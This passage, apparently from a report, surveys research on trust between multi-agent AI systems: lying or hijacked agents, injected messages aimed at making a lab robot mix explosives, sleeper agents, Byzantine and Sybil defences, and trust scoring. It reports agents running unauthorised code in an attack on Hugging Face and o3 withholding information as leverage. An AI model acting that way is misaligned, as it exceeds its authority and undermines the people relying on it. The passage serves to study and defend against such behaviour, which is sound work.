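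Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured how suspicious seven language models were separately from how well they could tell corrections from manipulation. They chose questions that each model answered consistently, some rightly and some wrongly. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer where the model was right, and for the right answer where it was wrong. Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling corrections from manipulation. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five of the seven gave way more readily and four became worse at telling the two apart. Telling the models to change an answer only on verifiable evidence mainly altered how readily they gave way, and only one became better at making the distinction. Models may respond differently to other agents than to users.

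One way to judge a report better is to check which other agents were in a position to know. Suppose the stairs are equally likely to be sound or collapsed, and each robot that looks at them is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If one robot looks and reports a collapse, the chance that the stairs have collapsed is 80 per cent. If two others also look and both report that the stairs are sound, the chance drops to 20 per cent. But if the other two have never been near the stairs, their belief that the stairs are sound is no evidence, and the chance should stay at 80 per cent. A team that only counts opinions would reject the report whether or not the other two had looked.

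This method is weak against an agent that lies only about things no other agent can see. The team then has to rely on that agent's record or check the stairs itself.

### Believing a liar

Anthropic tested how well Claude models detect a liar among agents whose reports partly overlap. In each episode, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, each of which reported on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. Because of the overlap, its lies would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

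As the bad scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Newer models closed more of the gap between a policy of trusting every scout and one that detected the liar perfectly. They can't have done this by distrusting everyone, because the scouts were their only source of information.

An agent with only one adviser has no conflicting reports to compare. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, an adviser that knew the right answer and was either helpful or malicious. The agents had to find a safe download among infected websites, pick the best deal from online listings that included a scam, or choose a software fix that didn't add security holes. Without advice, the models' average success rates ranged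 from 67 to 74 per cent. Helpful advice raised the overall success rate by about 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by about 41.

The models could often recognise the bad advice, but they often didn't act on this information about the adviser. When asked to rate the advised action before taking it, they rated it negatively on average if the advice was malicious and positively if it was helpful. A program that used these ratings to decide when to ignore the adviser brought performance under malicious advice back towards the level without advice, and kept most of the benefit of good advice. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks.

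Time pressure may make this kind of credulity worse. Robinson and colleagues describe an agent in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that at first reasoned it should not harm outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as approval and ran unauthorised code, although the other agent had no power to authorise anything.

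### Facts that only one member knows

Anthropic also ran an experiment where the group needed to listen to lone members. In a hidden-profile task, the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice, and only one member knows each fact that reveals the right one. Groups of four agents discussed decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then voted between two options. Each model played 400 episodes.

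A majority chose the better option in about 85 per cent of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17 to 36 per cent with the other models. If four agents voted by coin toss, the better option would get at least three votes 31 per cent of the time. Single agents that had all the facts were right almost every time.

Anthropic points out that simply making agents more or less sceptical would improve results in one of these experiments and worsen them in the other. Mythos 5 did best in both, which suggests that an agent can reduce both errors by getting better at telling what to trust.

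Low scores on hidden-profile tasks don't necessarily mean that agents distrust a lone member. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks and tested 15 models on them in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. In one task, the group must choose an evacuation route. One member knows that the river is just below a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, so each member may see little reason to mention what it knows.

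Li and colleagues tested whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to believe one another by making every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents readily used one another's facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they hadn't shared them. This test doesn't rule out disbelief later in a discussion, because the agents shared their facts before the group had formed an opinion. The group may be less likely to believe a member who speaks up after the others have agreed.

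Human groups have similar trouble. A meta-analysis cited by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience* found that they spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows. In a smaller comparison by Li and colleagues, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, still well below the 60.4 per cent people achieved when they had all the facts from the start.

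Adding a sceptic had mixed results. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to be adversarial, the group's accuracy rose from 23 to 49 per cent, but the same change cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89 to 31 per cent. A short routine worked better on the 18 tasks. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts, gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and summed up the evidence before voting. Accuracy rose from 4–17 per cent to 73–80 per cent across the three models tested. Babu and colleagues also improved group decisions by choosing who should speak next, for example by asking the member who had spoken least for a new fact.

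### Warnings against malicious messages

The simplest defence against a lying or hijacked agent is to warn the others to be careful. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested such warnings in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Once the agents were working, the researchers sent one of them a message designed to make the laboratory's robot mix an explosive. Agents that believed the message often passed it on in their own words.

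The researchers tried four defences. Two were general warnings in every agent's instructions. One told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told them to actively stop those messages from spreading. The other two defences were false memories of safely handling a different malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address. In one memory the agent just refused, and in the other it also alerted its colleagues. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless requests and recorded how often they complied. The table shows the averages for five OpenAI models and the results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

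| Defence | No explosion, average | Harmless requests accepted, average | No explosion, GPT-4o | Harmless requests accepted, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% | 81% | 92% |
| Warning to beware | 87% | 52% | 100% | 26% |
| Warning to beware and resist | 88% | 61% | 100% | 17% |
| False memory of refusing | 83% | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| False memory of refusing and alerting others | 90% | 88% | 94% | 92% |

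With either warning, this version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it also refused most of the harmless requests. In signal detection terms, the warnings mostly raised the cut-off. The false memories made the laboratory safer without making the agents refuse more harmless requests, perhaps because an example shows an agent what a malicious message looks like. But the false memory of refusing didn't help GPT-4o mini, which avoided an explosion in only half of its runs, the same as with no defence.

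How often agents accept odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, since a careful agent might reasonably query a strange request before carrying it out. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is rough, and they didn't measure how much work the laboratory got done. The attacks were simple and the models are now old, so the study's percentages may not apply to current agents. The study still gives a reason to measure both kinds of error when testing a defence.

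### What a good record does

An agent could trust each partner according to its record instead of being equally suspicious of all of them. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) tested how such records influence language models, using a quiz called KAIROS. They recorded a model's own answer to each question, then showed it its peers' answers and an invented history of how often those peers had agreed with it, from never to always, and asked again. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, gave the right final answer.

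| Model's own answer | Peers' answer | Peers had never agreed before | Peers had always agreed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Right | The most plausible wrong answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Right | The least plausible wrong answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 9.2% | 2.9% |

A record of agreement made the peers more influential whether they were right or wrong. When peers with a better record opposed the model, it corrected 5.4 percentage points more of its mistakes but also abandoned 13.5 to 22.4 points more of its right answers. The extra trust would therefore improve the model's overall accuracy only if peers corrected its mistakes at least two and a half times as often as they challenged its right answers.

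Song and colleagues based each peer's record on how often it agreed with the model, so a peer that repeated all the model's mistakes would have had a better record than one that corrected them. An agent that judges its partners this way will listen most to those that share its errors. A record of how often each partner was right would be a better guide.

Even an accurate record can mislead if a partner's aims have changed. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), Ellawela had GPT-5.1 agents play 188 games of Avalon, in which a loyal majority tries to complete missions and a secret minority tries to sabotage them. In the main series, the same five agents played 50 games and kept notes on one another between games. Each game, they received new random roles and learned everyone's role at the end.

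From game 21 onwards, the two players with the best reputations joined approved teams 46 per cent more often than the two with the worst. The difference was 38 per cent when the times players chose themselves were left out. But roles were random, so a player's loyalty in past games gave no information about its loyalty in the next one. The agents tended to call a player "straightforward" after games in which it had been loyal. One player, Bob, earned this description 27 times when loyal and never when disloyal. Some reputations may therefore have partly reflected which roles players happened to get.

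Past games could still help if they taught players how a saboteur behaves. The saboteurs won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Some agents also saw the risk of relying on reputation. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

Saboteurs can deliberately build a good record and then exploit it. They let an early mission succeed to look loyal in none of six games at the lowest reasoning setting, but in nine of 12 games at the two higher settings. In a larger set of 76 games at the lowest setting, they did so in 36 per cent, so the increase is probably smaller than the first comparison suggests.

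### Hostile teammates

A group can also lose information because its members are unpleasant to one another. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) told every agent in a team to be very unkind, uncooperative and distrustful, among other things. They compared the number of milestones reached by these teams and by teams without that instruction.

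In coding tasks, the hostile agents argued much more, but only one of four models, Grok-3, reached significantly fewer milestones. In open-ended research tasks, GPT-4o's average fell from 10.5 milestones to 3.5, Grok-3's from 17.0 to 11.8 and DeepSeek V3.1's from 9.7 to 5.8, while Claude Sonnet 4's hardly changed. In price negotiations, GPT-4o agents reached agreement 37 per cent of the time without the instruction and 1 per cent with it. Telling agents to be very agreeable raised the agreement rate to 71 per cent, but barely improved results in the coding and research tasks.

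Keluskar and colleagues suggest that code is less vulnerable because it has to follow formal rules even when the agents writing it don't get along. A research plan has no such rules, so a good idea may go nowhere unless another agent accepts it. Some of the damage came from the instruction's harsh wording, and scepticism without hostility can be much less harmful, at least for some models. When the researchers instead asked agents to be direct and sceptical of consensus, GPT-4o's research score recovered to 8.9, but Grok-3 and DeepSeek improved only slightly.

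### Withholding help without distrust

Agents sometimes withhold information from one another even when given no reason for distrust. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) placed ten copies of a model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces of information that other agents might hold. A public directory showed who held what. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers told all the agents to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

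A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each finished task. The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to see why the models did worse. In one version, the system made all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks. In the other, the system answered every request, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of the program's total.

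| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 understood how to do the tasks, since it did almost perfectly when it didn't have to rely on other copies of itself for answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered well but was poor at asking. In o3's private reasoning, 39 per cent of entries mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. One entry called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared almost tripled the number of tasks o3 completed.

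The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. Yadav and colleagues attribute its poor score with automated requests to withholding, but anything like withholding appeared in only 0.1 per cent of its private reasoning. It also did much better when it made its own requests. It may instead have struggled to handle so many automated requests. All eight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

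### Telling distrust from other causes

An agent may withhold a fact because it distrusts its teammates, wants something in return, or hasn't realised that the fact matters. These cases look the same from the outside, but an observer is more likely to tell them apart if they can change the situation than if they can only read the messages.

One way to test whether an agent is withholding information out of distrust is to vary its partner's record. If the agent shares less with a partner that has misled it than with one that has been reliable, and everything else is the same, distrust is a likely cause, because an agent holding out for a better deal has no reason to treat the two differently. Another way is to vary what the agent could lose. An agent that fears betrayal should share more once its partner can no longer harm it. Offering a bonus for sharing is less informative, because it could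 persuade an indifferent agent or outweigh a suspicious agent's fears.

When a group ignores a fact, an observer can give that fact to every agent, as Li and colleagues did. If the group then uses it, the problem was that no one had shared it. If the group still ignores it, the observer can present it as a reading from a sensor that every agent trusts. A group that accepts the reading but rejected the same fact from a teammate probably distrusts the teammate. If it rejects both, it may have misunderstood the fact or become too attached to its earlier choice.

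One cause can also lead to another. When agents refuse to share for no good reason, their teammates have grounds to distrust them and may refuse in turn, much as the agents in the migration experiment came to have real enemies. The earliest refusals are therefore the most informative, because nobody has yet done anything to provoke them. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, o3 completed about 15 per cent of the possible tasks in 10-round runs, 17 per cent in 20-round runs and 25 per cent in 30-round runs. If growing distrust had been the main cause, o3 should have done worse in the longer runs.

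## Protocols that tolerate untrustworthy members

A team often can't find out in time which member misled it, or why. It may still be able to act safely if it follows a suitable protocol, a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages and deciding what to do. Some protocols work no matter which members are untrustworthy, as long as there are few enough of them. These protocols must tolerate Byzantine faults, in which a member behaves arbitrarily, because it is either broken or lying, and may send conflicting messages to different members.

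### The Byzantine generals

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes an army camped around a city. Its generals communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. When a commander sends an order, all loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

Suppose a lead robot tells robots A and B to take either the north stairs or the south stairs, and one of the three may be a traitor. A hears "north" from the lead, but B reports that the lead said "south". If B is lying and the lead is honest, A must go north. If the lead is the traitor, it may have told B "south". A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must go north in both. By the same reasoning, B must go south whenever the lead tells it to. A traitorous lead can therefore send the two honest robots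 to different stairs, and no rule for interpreting the messages can prevent this.

A fourth robot, C, solves the problem. A, B and C tell one another what they heard from the lead, and each follows the majority of the three versions it now has. If C is the traitor and the lead said "north", A and B each hear "north" from the lead and from each other, so both go north whatever C tells them. If the lead is the traitor and said "north" to A and B but "south" to C, all three have two norths and one south, so they go north together without knowing who the traitor was.

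In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors. Six robots can't tolerate two traitors, for example, because three can't tolerate one. If six robots had a method that tolerated two traitors, three robots could use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would still work.

The protocol needs many more messages as the number of traitors grows, because the robots have to relay reports of what others heard from others. Four robots need 9 messages to agree on one order despite one traitor. Seven robots need 156 messages to tolerate two traitors, and ten need 3,609 to tolerate three. Accepting approximate agreement, such as letting generals attack within ten minutes of one another, doesn't lower the number of members needed.

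The protocol also requires that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. The players in the electronic mail game had no such reliable channel. Even with a reliable channel, the robots only agree on what the lead said, which may be wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty sensor produces a meaningless reading, the protocol only ensures that every processor uses the same meaningless reading. For important information, they recommend several sensors. Each robot can send its own reading through the protocol, and then they can all take a majority vote. A few traitors can change the result only if the honest robots were almost evenly divided.

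Agreement also doesn't make a traitor do its part. The stag hunt with a lying member needed all four hunters, so agreement couldn't have made the hunt succeed, but it could have helped the other three switch to hares together.

### What signatures change

The lead could make A and B disagree because neither could prove which order it had received. Suppose the lead must sign its orders with a signature that anyone can check and nobody can forge. If it sends "north" to A and "south" to B, they can exchange the signed orders and compare them. Only the lead could have signed both, so A and B identify it as the traitor and follow a default they chose beforehand, such as staying put. If B is the traitor instead, it can't forge an order from an honest lead. Three robots can now tolerate one traitor, and with enough rounds of relaying, a group of any size can tolerate any number of traitors.

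Signatures protect well against a member misquoting someone else, but they don't stop an agent from signing a false report about a floor that nobody else has scanned. Traitors can also share their signatures with one another, so a signature reliably identifies the signer only if its owner has guarded it.

### Discarding extreme values

Robots often need to agree on a number, such as a speed or a heading, and can communicate only with their neighbours. In the simplest method, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. A single robot that never changes its value can then pull the whole group to that value, whatever it is.

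LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a rule that prevents this. Each agent assumes that at most *F* members are bad. It discards the *F* highest values above its own and the *F* lowest values below its own. If there are fewer than *F* values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the rest with its own value.

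Suppose *F* is 1, a robot's own value is 11, and its neighbours report 10, 12, 12 and 50. The robot discards the 50 and the 10, then averages 11, 12 and 12 to get about 11.67. Averaging all five values would have given 19. The robot cannot determine whether the 50 came from a lying neighbour or a broken sensor, and it also discards the 10, which was a good value.

This rule always keeps the honest agents within the range of values they started with. If a liar's high value survives the discarding, the agent receiving it must have discarded *F* values at least as high. At most *F* of these *F* + 1 values can come from liars, so at least one comes from an honest agent, and the liar's value is no higher than that one.

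Agents can stay within a safe range and still fail to agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a network of eight agents in two groups of four, with *F* set to 2. Each agent has links to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other group. If one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, every agent sees exactly two values that differ from its own and discards both as a precaution against two possible liars. The groups never agree, even though no agent is faulty and splitting the network would require removing five agents.

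LeBlanc and colleagues proved exactly which networks avoid this when bad members tell all their neighbours the same thing. For any two separate groups of agents in the network, either every member of one group must have at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its own group, or at least *F* + 1 members of the two groups combined must have that many. Enough agents then hear from more outside neighbours than they can ignore. A separate condition applies when bad members tell different neighbours different things.

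The rule can also suppress important information that only one agent has. Suppose five robots are estimating the temperature in a building, and each receives the values of all the others. Four are far from the fire and have values of 20, 21, 21 and 22 degrees. The fifth has seen the fire and has a value of 400. With *F* set to 1, the other four discard the 400. The fifth discards the 20 and averages the rest with its own value, which gives 116. Its value then falls to 45 in the second round and to about 27 in the third, close to the values of the robots that never saw the fire.

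LeBlanc and colleagues recommend the method for cases where any value within the honest agents' starting range is acceptable. Choosing a meeting time or a common heading is such a case. A rare report, such as a fire alarm, needs a separate channel so that agents check it instead of averaging it with other values.

### Can language-model agents reach agreement?

These protocols specify exactly what each member must do, but language-model agents usually decide for themselves how to respond to messages. They can fail to agree even when nobody is trying to stop them. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a game in which each agent started with a whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on any one of these numbers. The agents saw one another's proposals and reasons, and the game ended when two thirds voted to stop.

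With no traitors, groups of Qwen3-14B agents succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and groups of the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with 16. A simple program could have solved the problem in two rounds by having each agent announce a number and then adopt the lowest.

Some of these failures involved suspicion. The 14B groups succeeded in 75.4 per cent of runs when the prompt didn't mention malicious agents, but in only 59.1 per cent when it said some might be present. With the warning, they also took about twice as long to agree. When Berdoz and colleagues added actual malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones, even one made success much rarer. The group usually failed because it ran out of time, and the malicious agents seldom tricked it into agreeing on a bad number.

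Ordinary software can do part of the job. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, play a similar game against traitors that pushed for very high or very low numbers. In some runs, a program removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them. The table shows how often all the honest agents ended on the same number when the program removed six proposals from each end, regardless of how many traitors there were. Each figure covers ten trials.

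| Traitors | No filter | Six removed from each end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even when there were no traitors, so part of its benefit came from giving the agents a small cluster of similar numbers to choose from. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that it was also bound to work well against traitors that always proposed extreme numbers. A traitor that proposed believable numbers might get past it. Larger and newer models may not need this much help to agree.

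Written answers have no highest or lowest to discard, so agents need another way to decide which to ignore. One method relies on each agent's stated confidence in its answer, which a liar can exploit by always claiming to be certain. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to *F* of the answers that score below its own, starting with the worst, then revises its answer using the rest.

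They compared the two methods on competition mathematics problems with four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries that gave wrong answers with full confidence. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents were right on 10 per cent of the problems when they used claimed confidence and on 93.3 per cent when they scored the answers themselves. Seven members are too few to guarantee agreement when three are adversaries, but on these problems an agent can recognise a good answer by working through it, without relying on the others.

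The honest agents in that test had solved every problem before they started talking, so they would have done best to ignore the other agents. Discussion was more useful in teams of mixed ability. On another set of problems, with four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one adversary, scoring raised the weaker agents' accuracy from 42 to 55 per cent and the stronger ones' from 68 to 72 per cent. The method depends on agents being good judges, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and keep its own wrong answer. They tested only one kind of adversary.

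Choosing a leader to propose an answer creates a different weakness, because the group may have to start again each time the leader is faulty. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) avoids this with a leaderless design in which several agents score every answer. The group combines their scores using the geometric median, a kind of average that a few extreme scores can't move far. This protects the group as long as most of the scoring agents are honest.

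### Physical evidence

All these methods count members, so an attacker can defeat them by pretending to be several members at once. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. If one hostile machine joins a team of six robots under five names, the team counts 11 members, which is enough to tolerate three traitors, but five of those members are the hostile machine.

Robots can use physical measurements to detect teammates that lie about their identity or location. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to do this. A robot can measure the direction a radio signal comes from, and if five supposed teammates always transmit from the same direction, they are probably one machine. Measuring the distance to a sender can expose an impostor that claims to be somewhere else. A robot's position can also serve as a second check on its identity, alongside a password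 or cryptographic key.

Many measurements of this kind can together be very accurate even if each one is unreliable. Suppose a robot checks each message from a neighbour to judge whether the neighbour is real or fake, and each check is right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If it goes with the majority of its checks, it will misjudge the neighbour less than 2 per cent of the time after 25 messages and less than once in 10,000 times after 101. It judges every neighbour separately, so these odds stay the same even if most of its neighbours are fake. According to Gil and colleagues, recent theoretical work has used such evidence to obtain stronger guarantees, which weaken gradually as the number of adversaries rises. The odds above depend on independent errors, but a metal wall that reflects one neighbour's signal could make every check on that neighbour wrong.

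Attackers can fake physical evidence too, for example by sending false satellite-positioning signals or manipulating a car's laser sensor so that it misjudges the distance to another car. Even knowing who and where a robot is doesn't show that it works carefully or honestly. Gil and colleagues stress that a machine's trustworthiness depends on its behaviour as well as its identity.

A robot's position can at least indicate what it was able to observe. Suppose one robot reports a fire, and radio measurements place it next to the room it says is burning and the others at the far end of the building. The others then have a good reason to send another robot to check, even though the first robot's reading is the most extreme.

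### Trust scores

A team that works together for longer can learn from its members' behaviour. A common method represents trust in an agent as a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible level of reliability is. Its two parameters, α and β, both start at 1. Each good report about the agent adds 1 to α, and each bad report adds 1 to β. The trust score is the distribution's mean, α/(α + β).

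A newcomer has a score of 1/2. After eight good reports and two bad ones, its score is 9/12, or 0.75. If the heavy robot drives onto a floor above a deep basement only when the reporting agent's score is above 0.8, a newcomer must first give four good reports in a row, which brings its score to 5/6, or about 0.83.

The spread of the curve shows how much evidence supports the score. An agent with 50 good and 50 bad reports also has a score of 0.5, but the standard deviation of its curve is only about 0.05, compared with 0.29 for the newcomer. The team can offer the newcomer a test task and keep the agent with 50 bad reports away from important work.

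An agent that becomes unreliable can keep a high trust score because of its earlier good reports. Suppose a robot gives 50 good reports, then its sensor breaks and every later report is bad. It takes 51 bad reports to bring its score below 0.5. If the team multiplies all the old evidence by 0.9 each time a new report arrives, it takes only seven. But a long record then carries only about as much weight as ten new reports, so a run of chance errors can ruin a reliable agent's score.

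*A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) describes a system like this for connected vehicles. Trust fades towards uncertainty over time, because an old sensor may have worn out. Repeated successes between the same vehicles count for less, because they aren't independent evidence. When reports conflict, a central broker groups the similar ones, treats the largest group as correct and lowers its trust in vehicles whose reports differ too much from that group. Several vehicles with low scores can therefore overrule one with an excellent reputation. The broker can also use hidden observers, which are trusted machines that listen and measure but stay silent unless they detect misbehaviour, so an attacker can't tell whether it is being watched.

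In a simulated junction, two vehicles lied together to discredit an honest roadside sensor. The system identified both liars about 70 per cent of the time, and their attack succeeded in roughly 6 to 12 per cent of cases. In a larger simulation of traffic in Cologne, under one setting, the system flagged about 45 per cent of reports from misbehaving vehicles and 10 per cent of those from honest ones. Müller and colleagues roughly estimated that banning a vehicle whenever the system flags all three reports in a batch would exclude 76.1 per cent of misbehaving vehicles and 1.49 per cent of honest ones after 15 batches.

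That small error accumulates if bans are permanent. On the same assumptions, the system would have banned about 14 per cent of the honest vehicles after 150 batches and 78 per cent after 1,500. Honest vehicles would be banned sooner if one damaged sensor caused several false alarms in a row. A long-running system needs a way to readmit banned members.

### Trust graphs and the cost of isolation

A trust graph adds information about which agents may communicate. *DynaTrust*, a system for language-model agents by Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), gives each agent a score and cuts its connections if the score falls below 0.3. It aims to catch sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular trigger makes them attack. A small model screens every instruction sent between agents. If an instruction isn't clearly harmless, a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise votes on whether to block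 it.

A harmful instruction changes an agent's score much more than a harmless one. Suppose a harmful instruction adds 5 to β, while a harmless one adds 1 to α. An agent with α at 21 and β at 1 has a score of 0.95. One harmful instruction lowers it to 0.78, and the agent then needs 105 harmless ones to recover. It would still take ten harmful instructions to bring the score from 0.95 to below 0.3, so a sleeper with a long good record can attack several times before the system cuts it off. In one trial of 100 turns, the system cut off an agent at turn 69, after repeated attacks. Until then, only the juries' decisions to block individual instructions protected the team.

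The next table compares *DynaTrust* with a strict policy that isolates an agent after one failed check. The tasks were programming problems, with one attack for every five ordinary tasks. The results are averages over four agent frameworks and five models from 2025 or earlier.

| Policy | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | not applicable |
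| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| *DynaTrust* | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Immediate isolation blocked slightly more attacks than *DynaTrust*, but the teams' completion rate on ordinary tasks was about 18 percentage points lower. Language models make occasional mistakes, and isolating an agent for each one soon removes members the team needs. *DynaTrust* also replaces an isolated agent with a fresh copy that has the same role but none of its memories, so the work can continue.

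Expelling an honest member also makes a team less able to withstand traitors. With unsigned messages, seven members can tolerate two traitors, but six can tolerate only one. An attacker might therefore gain more from getting an honest member expelled than from lying.

The juries in *DynaTrust* are also vulnerable because they give more weight to jurors who claim to be confident, the same kind of signal that liars exploited in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Li, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes most jurors are honest, and that a group of malicious agents could dominate the jury in one area of expertise.

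A high score can also lead other agents to reveal too much to the agent that holds it. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) varied how much one agent trusted another that asked it for information. In one scenario, a project manager needs only the total payroll, but a very trusting agent might hand over everyone's name and salary. Across 1,488 exchanges, higher trust helped the agents complete their tasks but also led them to reveal more than the tasks required. Splitting a secret among several agents, so that no single agent could give it away, reduced the leaks, as did adding a guardian agent to supervise the exchange. A good record is therefore a reason to believe an agent's reports, but it shouldn't automatically give the agent access to everything.

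### When identical agents fail together

All of these methods need some limit on how many members are faulty, or on how often their errors coincide. Suppose each member of a seven-agent team has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty on a given task, independently of the others. With unsigned messages, the team can tolerate two faulty members, and the chance of having more than two is about 0.4 per cent. A team of 13 can tolerate four, and the chance of having more than four is about 0.03 per cent.

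Now suppose the members are all copies of one model, and 5 per cent of tasks contain something that makes every copy fail. The chance of too many faults is then 5 per cent whether the team has seven members, 13 or 100. Adding copies increases the team's cost without reducing this risk.

Members that run the same faulty software may also outvote the one member that is right. Suppose a robot with a value of 11 discards the most extreme value on each side of its own, then averages the rest with its own. If three of its four neighbours have the same fault and report 50 instead of 12, while the fourth correctly reports 10, the robot discards the 10 and one of the 50s. Its new value is the average of 11, 50 and 50, which is 37. Signatures don't help either, because every faulty member can put a valid signature on the same wrong value.

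Earlier experiments suggest this danger is real. In Anthropic's migration experiment, copies of the same model all misjudged one another's motives in the same way. More than half of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 cybersecurity test joined the attack on Hugging Face, while classical protocols with unsigned messages work only if fewer than a third of members are untrustworthy. But the agents influenced one another, so the number that joined doesn't show how many would have done so alone.

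Replacing a bad member may not remove a shared flaw. A fresh copy of a sleeper agent lacks any malicious instructions stored in the old one's memory, but if the trigger is in the model itself, the copy has it too. A different model, a physical sensor or an ordinary program that tests the result is less likely than a copy to fail on the same tasks. Even different models can share flaws if they learned from similar data, so a team needs to measure how often its members fail together before it assumes that no more than two in seven will be wrong at once.

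## Norms and commitments that restore and sustain trust

A team that expels a robot for three wrong reports may later find that a loose cable caused them. Before it takes the robot back, the team needs evidence that the robot is now safe to rely on. The robot's own assurance is weak evidence, because a robot that meant to cheat would give the same assurance.

### Signals that only a trustworthy agent would pay for

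Suppose a trustworthy newcomer values later cooperation with the team at 10, and an exploitative one would gain 6 by joining and then betraying it. The team asks every newcomer to do some unrewarded work first, which reduces the newcomer's total gain by 8. The trustworthy newcomer still comes out 2 ahead, but the exploitative one would lose 2, so it stays away. Any reduction between 6 and 10 separates the two. If the reduction is below 6, both will do the work, and if it is above 10, neither will.

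No entry price will screen out exploitative newcomers if betrayal is worth more to them than honest cooperation is to trustworthy ones. An exploitative agent that could gain 12 from betrayal would pay any price a trustworthy agent would. The team then has to make betrayal less valuable, for example by denying newcomers access to its passwords.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of how states reassure each other. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that trustworthy players can do this if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They can signal their trustworthiness by cooperating on a smaller matter first. In a 2005 book, Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of steps to withdraw from Europe that an expansionist leader would have avoided.

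*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out Kydd's model, in which a benign player has the payoffs of a stag hunt and a hostile player has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Neither player knows whether its partner is benign or hostile.

| Outcome for the player | Benign player | Hostile player |
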